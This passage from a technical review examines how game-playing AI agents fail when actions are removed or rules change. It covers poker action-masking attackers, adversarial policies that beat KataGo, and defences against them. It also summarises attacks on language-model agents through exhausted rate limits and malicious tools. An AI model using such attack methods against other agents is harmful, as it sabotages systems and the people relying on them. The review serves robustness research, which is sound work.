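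As a rough comparison, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, built learners to exploit fixed opponents in Kuhn poker. The better method estimated how often the opponent bluffed with the Jack and called with the Queen, then computed a best response. It needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum profit against a typical opponent, and several hundred against most others. Even so, exploring for 50 hands and then switching to the best response was a good choice in matches of 50 to 400 hands. Those opponents made only subtle mistakes. A player who folds to every bet is much easier to exploit, so that player's opponent could reasonably adapt faster, though still not in four hands.

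An opponent can also adapt without further training. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that uses a record of its earlier hands against the same player. Its training opponents included past versions of itself and deliberately flawed strategies. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from weak opponents, compared with 0.5 for a similar agent without the record or the flawed training opponents. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. It also did well against flawed strategies it had never faced. If such an agent were player two, freezing its network wouldn't keep its behaviour fixed, so in a test that relied on freezing, its adaptation could look like brittleness in player one.

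### When losing an option helps

In a zero-sum game, losing actions can never raise a player's value. The value is the best result that the player can guarantee against the most harmful reply:

value = max over the player's strategies, min over the opponent's strategies, of the player's average result

Removing some of a player's actions leaves it fewer strategies to choose from and doesn't change the opponent's possible replies, so the best score the player can guarantee itself can't rise. Its actual score can still rise if it used the removed action badly. For example, a player who always calls with the Jack in Kuhn poker would score higher if it couldn't.

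Telling the opponent about the restriction doesn't help either. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, the best strategy to announce in advance is also an equilibrium strategy, which already assumes the worst possible reply. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) proves the corresponding result for games with a sequence of moves.

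When the players' interests partly coincide, giving up an action can pay. Conitzer's example has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player gets one more point from Up than from Down, whatever the column player does. The column player expects Up and chooses Left, so each gets 1. If the row player can no longer play Up and the column player knows it, the column player switches to Right and the row player gets 2. Promising to play Down isn't enough, because the row player would want to break the promise and play Up to get 3.

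The row player benefits only because the column player adapts, and an opponent's adaptation also caused the harm in Kuhn poker. If the column player had kept playing Left, losing Up would have lowered the row player's score from 1 to 0. A test with a fixed opponent would correctly measure that loss but miss the gain that comes after the opponent adapts.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the theory of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost $22,000, more than the house is worth to the buyer, so a seller who would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale has to sell at that price.

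This works only if the seller can see the commitment and nobody can undo it. The seller could undo it, for example, by paying the third party to cancel the bet. If both sides commit to incompatible prices before hearing from each other, there is no sale. The same requirement applies when a learning agent loses an action by accident, because its partner has to discover the restriction before responding to it.

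The other player can also respond in unhelpful ways. In a negotiation game with 11 possible offers, Kujur restricted one player to a single offer, and the other player learned to reject that offer more often. Letting the restricted player choose among three offers removed the loss.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of removing the option to defect depends on whether one player or both lose it. *Changing the Game* (2026) uses a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If both players lose the option, each gains 2 points. But if only one player loses it, that player gets 0, because the other still does better by defecting and gets 4.

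Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, found that adding a third, seemingly useless action can solve this problem. This "painful" option gives both players 0.5 when one uses it against a defector. If the first player gives up defection, it can still respond to a defector with the painful option. The second player then does better by giving up defection too, after which both cooperate and get 3. Neither gains by stopping partway, so each can safely give up its best action before the other does.

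## Adversaries that choose which actions to remove

In the experiments so far, the researcher decided in advance which action a player would lose. An attacker would instead look for the removals that do the most harm. Kujur trained a program to find them, and in Leduc poker the player lost two to six times as much as it did with random removals. But a player that trained from the start with the attacker removing actions did no better, so these losses aren't good evidence of brittle policies. There is much better evidence in Go, where opponents who follow the ordinary rules have repeatedly beaten superhuman programs by luring them into positions that amateurs handle easily.

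### The attacker's problem

The attacker chooses a mask for player one. The mask can bar a different action at each information set but must always leave at least one, and a budget k limits how many information sets it can affect. Kujur sets out two nested problems:

- Player one looks for the policy π*(M) that earns the most under a given mask M.
- The attacker looks for the mask M, within its budget, that makes the average result of π*(M) as low as possible.

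The attacker therefore tries to lower the score of a player that has already adapted to the mask. If both problems were solved exactly, the adaptation shortfall would be zero and all the damage would be lost capability. Learning programs only approximate these solutions, so some shortfall is possible in practice.

The attacker sees everything player one sees, including the private card. It learns with REINFORCE and receives player one's losses as its reward. Training alternates between 500 hands of self-play under the current mask and one adjustment to the attacker, and this cycle repeats 20 to 25 times. Player two doesn't appear in the two formal problems, but it keeps learning too in most of the experiments.

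### Results in larger poker games

Kujur made Leduc poker harder by adding card ranks, up to 20 instead of three. The victims were DQN agents that had first trained without a mask. The table shows player one's average chips per hand over five runs. The last two columns give the learned attacker's damage divided by the random attacker's, measured from the score without removal, and the most a player can lose in one hand:

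| Ranks | Information sets | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Ratio of damage | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.3 | 13 |
| 5 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 5.8 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 6.0 | 21 |
| 20 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 5.4 | 41 |

The study's main finding is that the learned attacker's advantage over random removal grows with the size of the game, from 2.2 times to 4.8 times. Those figures are ratios of average results. If the ratio is calculated from damage instead, it jumps once as the game grows and then stays roughly level. The jump comes mostly from the random attacker, whose damage halves from 1.07 chips in the smallest game to 0.54 in the largest. The learned attacker's damage rises only from 2.47 to 2.91, which is within the margin of error. Its attack gets weaker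 relative to the stakes, since player one's average loss falls from 20% to 7% of the largest possible loss.

Kujur calls the growth an empirical trend, not a scaling law, but the evidence is weak even for a trend. It comes from only four games, and if the two quantities were unrelated, a sample that small would still show a correlation as strong as the reported 0.79 about one time in five.

However, the attacker does have an advantage over random removal. In ordinary Leduc with Q-learning agents, Kujur compared the learned mask with random masks that affected the same number of information sets, about 65. Player one averaged −2.32 under the learned mask and −1.03 under the random ones. Kujur attributes this advantage to which decisions the attacker targets. But player one visited only 71 to 74 information sets in related runs, so any two masks of this size must share at least 56 of them.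 (The table's figure of "about 50" seems too low.) The masks probably differ more in which action they remove at each decision than in which decisions they affect.

An attacker that can't see player one's card still does considerable damage. Using only the betting history and the shared card, it brought the average down to −1.71, compared with −2.30 for an attacker that also saw the private card and −0.98 for random removal. The two attackers' margins of error are wide and overlap, so the value of seeing the card is uncertain.

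Results for the same kind of attack also vary between experiments. Q-learning agents in ordinary Leduc averaged between −2.30 and −3.50 under a learned mask. Player one averaged −2.57 when the two players shared a DQN network and −1.53 when they used separate networks. Kujur takes this as evidence that sharing a network doesn't cause the collapse, but sharing may well account for a large part of it.

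### Grid worlds and replaced actions

Kujur also tested two grid worlds. In the first, a prey tries to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 board while a predator tries to intercept it. The prey's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.04 under random removal and to −0.58 under the learned attacker. Always removing "up" made no difference, because the prey found other routes.

An attacker with a large enough budget can make this game unwinnable for the prey. Only one move leads into the goal from each neighbouring square, so blocking those moves keeps the prey out permanently. Any resulting drop in the prey's score therefore reflects lost capability.

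In the second grid world, two players compete for resources on a 4-by-4 board, and each player's reward is the difference between their totals. The learned attacker lowered player one's result by 0.13, and random removal lowered it by 0.10. Removing "up" everywhere raised it by 0.32. Losing an action can't raise a player's value in a zero-sum game, so the agents were probably still far from good play, which may be because they had 18,604 situations to learn. The 0.03 difference between the two attackers therefore means little, since removing "up" appeared to help player one by about ten times as much.

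The earlier comparison between removing and replacing actions is also weak evidence about which kind of attack can do more harm. In Kuhn poker, an adversary that learned to remove actions lowered player one's average to −1.01, while one that learned to replace actions, with the same amount of training, lowered it only to −0.24. But an adversary that could replace actions without restriction could have matched the one that removed them.

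### What the attacker learned in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to check the attacker's work by hand. Each of player one's six information sets has two actions, so a budget of six lets the attacker dictate every move. The mask that Kujur prints makes player one check and then call with the Jack, bet with the Queen, and check and then fold with the King. Against the best response:

- The Jack always loses 2 chips.
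- The Queen wins 1 from a Jack and loses 2 to a King, for an average of −1/2.
- The King always loses 1.

The average is −7/6, or about −1.17. If player two takes a random action 15% of the time, as these agents did, player one should average −1.04. In three tests with a full budget, the measured averages were −0.98, −1.01 and −1.03. Player one has no choices left, so none of this damage comes from its policy. As expected, a mask trained against one agent therefore worked just as well against others.

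The attacker didn't find the worst mask. Making player one call with the Jack and fold everything else would lower its value to −4/3.

Smaller budgets show a more serious problem. These are averages over ten runs:

| Budget | Learned removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| 5 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.98 | −0.92 |

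At a budget of four, random removal does clearly more harm. One likely reason is how the program enforces the budget. The attacker trains as if it could affect every information set, but the program then keeps only the k removals the attacker is most confident about. Those aren't necessarily the most harmful, and removals that work well together may do little when some are missing.

The random attacker also seems to have been only partly random, picking its information sets at random but always removing the bet. With a budget of six, it produced −0.92 with almost no variation between runs, the same result a player gets by always checking and folding against these opponents.

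### Measuring the importance of a decision

The contingent action capacity from the previous section counts the decisions a player still has. Kujur refines it by weighting each remaining decision by two quantities:

value-weighted capacity = Σ (probability of reaching the decision) × (value of the best action − value of the forced action)

The forced action is the one that a mask would leave. For example, suppose both players in Kuhn poker play equilibrium strategies, and player one uses the one that always checks first. Player one then faces a bet with the Queen in 2/9 of all hands and with the King in 1/18. Calling and folding with the Queen are equally good, so the Queen's decision contributes 2/9 × 0 = 0 to the value-weighted capacity. Folding the King turns a win of two chips into a loss of one, so the King's decision contributes 1/18 × 3 = 1/6. Weighting by reach alone would instead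 make the Queen's decision four times as important as the King's.

This is a sensible way to find the decisions that matter most against a given opponent. Across all budgets in Kuhn poker, the value-weighted measure correlated with player one's results at 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 for reach alone. Kujur also tried a simple attacker that removed the best action at the three most valuable decisions. It lowered player one's average to −0.29, compared with −0.22 for the learned attacker and −0.19 for random removal, but the margins of error overlap.

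Kujur goes further and states that masking one decision makes a player lose at least the decision's reach probability times its value gap. That is false if the opponent is fixed and the player can change the rest of its policy. Suppose a player always takes the left corridor of a maze, where it unlocks a chest worth 10 points. The right corridor leads to an open chest worth 9. If the attacker masks "unlock", the formula gives a loss of at least 1 × 10 = 10 points, but a player that can retrain will go right and lose only 1.

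The study also gives an upper limit on the damage, the sum of the same products over all the masked decisions. This limit fails when the opponent can adapt. According to the formula, removing the Queen's call in Kuhn poker should do no damage, since the gap is zero. But player two can then bluff more often with the Jack, and player one's game value falls from −1/18 to −1/12. Kujur acknowledges that the formulas don't account for how masking one decision affects others. They also leave out its effect on the opponent, which was the main cause of the collapse in Kuhn poker.

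### Why the victims don't recover

Kujur reports that victims fail to recover however long they train under the mask. In one test on the five-rank game, an agent played 15,000 more hands under the attacker's final mask, and its average kept moving between −1.2 and −2.1. A comparison in ordinary Leduc helps to explain why:

| Mask in use | Player one's average |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the final test | −0.58 |
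| During continued training and the test | −2.65 |
| During training from scratch and the test | −2.71 |

An agent that learned the game under the mask from the start did no better than one that had to adapt, which suggests that the old policy wasn't the problem. Kujur describes the larger losses as a "long-run adaptation failure", but player one's adaptation probably isn't the cause, because more practice against a fixed opponent shouldn't make a player lose two more chips per hand. The opponent was also practising, and it had time to learn how to exploit a player with fewer options.

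The second row comes closest to a test of brittleness, because neither player could adapt. Player one's result fell by 0.63 chips. Splitting that fall into lost capability and adaptation shortfall would also require the score of an agent trained under the mask against the same frozen opponent. The study tested a frozen opponent in Kuhn poker, where player one averaged −0.841 compared with −0.975 in self-play, but the margin of error on the −0.841 is 0.36.

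Agents trained with actions dropping out at random averaged −1.82 under attack, compared with −2.45 for ordinary agents. The margins of error overlap, so even this modest benefit is uncertain. Training with a collection of persistent random masks didn't help, and those agents averaged −2.64. These results fit the explanation that the masked game is worth much less to player one, in which case no training method can win back most of the loss.

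Kujur suggests protecting the decisions with the highest value-weighted capacity, for instance by providing backups for the most important actions at those decisions. This changes the game instead of the policy, so it could restore capability that training can't, but nobody has tested it in these games.

### Who can remove an agent's actions

The attacker in these experiments is very powerful because it observes player one's situation before every move and withdraws a different action each time. Kujur compares it to someone who controls the simulator, platform or operating layer on which an agent runs. For example, a company that hosts an agent could refuse particular commands at particular moments.

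Outsiders usually have cruder methods. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers language-model agents that depend on online services. If two applications share a limit on requests to a service, an attacker who controls one can use up the limit and cut the other off. On a shared computer, an attacker can slow another agent's tools by flooding the disk or network with permitted operations. In both cases the attacker never touches the agent, its instructions or its tools. Choosing the target helps the attacker here too, since failures in security-critical tools led agents to skip required protections far more often than random failures did.

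A tool's supplier has more direct control. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that keep an agent waiting with endless loops or encrypt the files that hold its memory and login details.

Most of these attacks make a tool fail or hang but leave it among the agent's options, so they are closer to dead actions than to masks. An agent that gets an error message can detect that something is wrong, while a poker agent gets no sign that its list of moves has been shortened. These attackers also usually can't disable an action for one decision and restore it for the next, so the poker results probably overstate how precisely an outsider could target individual decisions.

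### Opponents who follow the rules

An opponent with no control over the action set can still steer an agent into positions it handles badly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated this in simulated sports between two robots, including a penalty shootout and a fight in a round arena. The victims had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents, for up to 1.36 billion time steps. The attacker was a new agent trained against a victim that was no longer learning. Such an attacker, called an adversarial policy, aims to make the victim play badly rather than to play well itself.

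An attacker doesn't have to take part in the contest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that share the victims' surroundings but neither fight nor cooperate with them. The bystanders earned rewards when the victims suffered damage or took longer to finish their task. They reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps, by 80% in a motorway driving simulation and by 40% at a simulated junction. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since even an excellent driver can't get past a blocked road. Training new victims against the same bystanders would show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

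In Go, a better player could almost certainly avoid the loss. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players can also pass, and the game ends after two consecutive passes.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but had no access to the parameters. It learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies.

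The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. The attacker left a few stones in territory that KataGo treated as its own. Under the scoring rules, those stones stopped the territory from counting, so when KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo moved without searching ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

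Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with an action mask, which made KataGo's policy safer by preventing a mistake. The mask removed passing as an option until nothing KataGo did could change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, while KataGo's strength stayed about the same.

A new attacker, trained against the masked program, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. This cyclic attack beat the unmasked KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

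The attacker loses to amateurs much weaker than KataGo, so it doesn't beat KataGo by being better at Go. KataGo had all its usual moves and the rules hadn't changed. Its lost capability was therefore zero, and the defeats came entirely from its own bad choices.

The weakness extends beyond one network and one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player at the attacker's amateur level should win almost no games against them.

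### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

The second defence alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the program met a series of different attackers. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The idea was that a network with a local view might be unable to recognise a large ring. These are the main results:

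| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
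| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, though some were harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the new cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker hardly ever beat the nine-round program when that program searched 4,096 positions.

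The gift attack comes closest to removing an action. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one, but this rule forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the trap. Tseng and colleagues add that the sacrifice would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

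Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the successful attack on the transformer and the separately trained attack on the nine-round program were both cyclic. To a human, the variations look much alike and are equally easy to defend against. The programs learned to handle the rings they had seen, but not rings in general.

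Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that builds such odd positions, so it may not learn to judge them. Agents learn their fallback actions poorly for a similar reason.

The researchers remain cautiously optimistic about adversarial training, because defending against any one known attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so faster ways to find weaknesses would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for situations that a policy handles badly, without training an opponent. A defender would still have to check that a real opponent could create those situations.

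In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues later alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% for an ordinary convolutional network to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games by the original cyclic attacker and didn't train a new attacker against their network. The earlier defences also did well against old attacks, so this result doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

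KataGo adopted transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. No attacks on these networks appear to have been published yet, so it's unclear whether they are harder to trap or just better at ordinary Go.

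## Game players that search ahead when the available moves change

Before each move, KataGo and most other strong board game programs simulate possible continuations rather than playing straight from a trained policy. If the simulator follows the new rules, it shows what each move now does, so the program can correct for an outdated policy without any training. But the policy also influences which continuations the program simulates, so an outdated one can keep it from simulating the moves that now matter.

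### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, called the prior, and an estimate of the position's value. The program then uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of continuations. Each simulation follows the highest-scoring moves from the current position until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search includes the estimate in the average for every move on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move it tried most often.

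The scores come from a rule known as PUCT. In simplified notation, the version in Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, is

score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that tried move a in this position.
- P(a) is the network's prior for the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is how many of them tried a.
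- C sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves that have a high prior but few trials.

### How an outdated network misdirects the search

Suppose an agent stands at a door that was open during training and is now shut. It can walk ahead, which wastes a turn because the agent stays where it is, or take a detour. The network gives walking ahead a prior of 0.9 and the detour 0.1. To isolate the effect of the priors, suppose the value estimates are already correct, at 0.5 for walking ahead and 0.6 for the detour. C is 1, and the search begins by trying each move once.

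The detour has the higher value from the start, but the agent uses 17 of its first 20 simulations to test walking into the door. If it is limited to 20 simulations, it walks into the door. The detour catches up in number of simulations only after about 250 in total.

If a mask had removed "ahead" instead, all 20 simulations would have gone to the detour. An action that stays available but does nothing can therefore waste far more of the search than one that disappears. (When several moves remain, their priors can still be a poor guide, for the same reasons that make fallback actions unreliable without search.)

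Outdated value estimates add to the problem. Suppose the network still values the square in front of the door at 0.9 because the goal used to be close. A simulation that walks into the door ends on the same square and gets the same estimate, reduced only by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, eight attempts in a row bring the estimate below the detour's 0.6. But Q is an average over all the simulations so far, so it falls below 0.6 only after 16 simulations, even if each one adds another attempt to the same sequence.

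### Mazes with moved openings

Tamassia and Böhmer tested this problem in mazes on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. Two horizontal walls crossed the grid, each with an opening on the left or the right. The agent trained with one arrangement of openings and then played with another, using a simulator that included the new walls. Walking into a wall had no effect and no penalty.

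Standard AlphaZero did worst when both openings changed sides. A larger search budget hardly helped, because each node in the search tree stands for a sequence of moves, not a square. Near a closed opening, an agent can combine walking into the wall, stepping back and returning into a huge number of sequences, all among squares that the network overvalues. Extra simulations mostly add more of these sequences.

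In PUCT, the exploration term follows the old priors, so exploring more in a changed maze still favors the moves those priors rate highly. Tamassia and Böhmer also tested a version without priors, but it still relies on the old value estimates. It also spreads its simulations over more moves, so it can't look as far ahead.

Their own method, Extra-Deep Planning, makes three changes:

- It sets C to 0, so the search always follows the highest average value. This also removes the priors from the formula, leaving only the network's value estimates to guide the search.
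- After each real move, it keeps the part of the tree that starts from the new position. If several branches lead there, it keeps the deepest.
- It blocks loops by deleting any move that leads back to a square already on the current path.

With these changes, the agent played optimally in every maze tested, even with small search budgets. It used the same kind of trained network as standard AlphaZero, so the gap between their scores is adaptation shortfall. However, some of the drop in score from the original maze is due to a longer route, which lowers even the best possible discounted score. For example, when the maze's openings switch from left and right to right and left, the agent has to cross the grid three times instead of once.

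Tamassia and Böhmer then undid each change separately in the two inverted mazes. Setting C to 1 lowered the score mainly at small budgets. Rebuilding the tree after every move lowered it more, though this effect also shrank as the budget grew. Without loop blocking, the score was close to zero at every budget. Even with 512 nodes, a search from a square near the old route stayed on the wrong side of the wall. This doesn't mean that loop blocking would be enough by itself. When C is 0, only falling averages move the search away from an overvalued area, so it depends on loop blocking more than standard AlphaZero does.

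The mazes were small and fully visible, every move had a predictable result, and the walls didn't move again after the change. If the walls kept moving, a saved tree could contain routes that no longer exist. Loop blocking also assumes that returning to a square is pointless, which would be wrong if the agent needed to step aside and come back.

### Brick Tic-Tac-Toe

Loop blocking can't help in a game where positions never repeat. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) introduces such a game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 7-by-7 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. A brick makes one square unusable, and the second player wins if the board fills up. Tan and Motani show that the first player can force a win wherever the brick is. Moving the brick therefore doesn't reduce a first player's capability, and every additional loss is adaptation shortfall.

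After two weeks of training with the brick in the centre, AlphaZero moved first and won all 100 games against a strong conventional program, even without search. When the brick was moved one square diagonally, AlphaZero lost all 100 games, whether it used no search, 100 simulations per move or 1,000. A plain tree search with no network won 9 games out of 100 with 1,000 simulations and 51 with 10,000, so AlphaZero's network seems to have made its play worse at 1,000 simulations.

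The results are less extreme over all 49 brick positions, with ten games for each:

| Brick positions in training | Games won, 100 simulations | Games won, 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

More search removed well over half of the losses for the agent trained with one position, although, as Tan and Motani emphasise, it wasn't enough for some positions. Varied training saved time during play. The agent trained with three positions won more games with 100 simulations, which took about 6 seconds per move, than the one-position agent did with 1,000, which took about 55 seconds.

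### Combining old estimates with a fresh search

AlphaZero consults its network throughout the search. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, instead run an ordinary tree search without a network, using an up-to-date simulator, and bring in the old Q-values only at the end. The agent takes the action with the highest

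α × Q_old(s, a) + (1 − α) × G(s, a)

Here G is the search's estimate. An α of 1 gives the old policy and an α of 0 gives search alone. The agent chooses α by briefly simulating several values and keeping the best.

They tested the method on four standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. In Frozen Lake, it crosses ice without falling into holes, and slippery ice replaces some of its moves with sideways ones. These are some of the average scores:

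| Task | Old Q-values | Search alone | AlphaZero | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, original | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, gravity five times as strong | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, pole twelve times as heavy | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Frozen Lake, 63% of moves go as intended | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Frozen Lake, 33% of moves go as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
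| Lunar Lander, strong wind | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

With stronger gravity, the combination scored the full 2,500, although the old Q-values were almost useless alone and search alone was mediocre. In 10 of the 17 changed settings, however, the combination only matched the better of its two parts. AlphaZero did better than the combination with two of the heavier poles, although Pettet and colleagues write that the combination comprehensively outperforms the alternatives. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, AlphaZero is a weak comparison because it scored −286 even without wind.

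They also proved a condition under which the combination must choose the best action:

α × ε + (1 − α) × δ ≤ ψ / 2

The old Q-values are off by at most ε and the search by at most δ, and ψ is the gap in true value between the best and second-best actions. For example, if ε is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the gap has to be at least 0.4. The required gap is always smallest when all the weight is on the more accurate source, so this guarantee can't explain why a mixture sometimes beats both. It probably does so because the two sources make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

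A corollary is meant to let the agent check the condition using only its old estimates, but it can't be right. When α is 1, it would guarantee that the old policy always picks the best action, however much the environment had changed. The error arises because the proof replaces ψ with an upper bound where it needs a lower bound.

### Chess with different rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used DeepMind's AlphaZero to study nine chess variants, including one without castling (moving the king and a rook together, usually to protect the king). They trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, so the results show how AlphaZero plays after training under the new rules.

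With a minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess and 51.3% without castling, counting a draw as half a win. The difference is small because both players lose the same option. No-castling chess was one of the four variants with the fewest draws.

Tomašev and colleagues also compared the new networks' priors with those of the network for ordinary chess, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average of log(p/q), where p is the probability of an opening according to the variant's network and q is its probability according to the ordinary one. Over the first 20 moves, counting both players, the divergence was 13.2 for no-castling chess, which means a typical move was about half as likely under the ordinary network as under the variant's. The divergence was 20.3 for a variant in which pawns can't advance two squares, where a typical move was a little over a third as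 likely.

Priors that are too low by a factor of two or three would delay a search much less than the ninefold preference for the shut door. Masking illegal moves also helps, because it raises the priors of the legal ones. In the variant with slower pawns, the new network gives 60% of its opening probability to four single-step pawn moves that get only 13% from the ordinary network. But the ordinary network gives 38% to a two-step pawn move that is now illegal, and masking that move alone raises the four moves' share to 21%.

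Outdated value estimates could do more damage. Tomašev and colleagues estimate that a knight is worth about three pawns in ordinary chess but only 1.8 in a variant where pawns can also move sideways. In that variant, a network trained on ordinary chess would probably refuse to give up a knight for two pawns, even though the trade is slightly favourable. Tomašev and colleagues didn't have the ordinary network play the variants, so how much its outdated estimates would weaken its play is unknown.

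### Using a network in another game

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero-style networks on one game for 20 hours, then had them play another game against networks trained on that game for 20 hours. Both players used 800 simulations per move. The researchers then trained the transferred networks on the new game for 20 hours and repeated the matches.

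In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In Misère Hex, whoever connects them loses. Minishogi is shogi on a smaller board with fewer kinds of piece. These are some of the transferred networks' win rates:

| Trained on | Played | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 3% |
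| Hex, 9 × 9 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 9 × 9 | 1% | 28% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |

Misère Hex has the same legal moves as Hex, but the player who connects their two sides loses, so the old network rates good positions as bad and bad ones as good. The search gets a correct result only when a simulation reaches the end of a game, which is usually too many moves away early in a game on a 121-cell board. Retraining from the 11-by-11 network worked very well, but starting from the 19-by-19 network worked worse than starting from random parameters.

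The high win rates without retraining, even those of 100% on a larger board, partly reflect undertrained opponents. Training runs faster on small boards, so a network trained on one completes more training in 20 hours than an opponent trained on the larger board. For the same reason, these matches can't measure adaptation shortfall.

### A chess player without search

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a transformer that doesn't search. They trained the network, which has 270 million parameters, to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in over 500 million positions. They didn't mask illegal moves, so the test shows separately whether the network plays legally and whether it plays well.

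Besides ordinary chess, it played two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The tournaments included five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine for Horde. The network also played people and programs on the website Lichess:

| Game | Legal moves | Tournament place, of six | Lichess rating |
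|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 |

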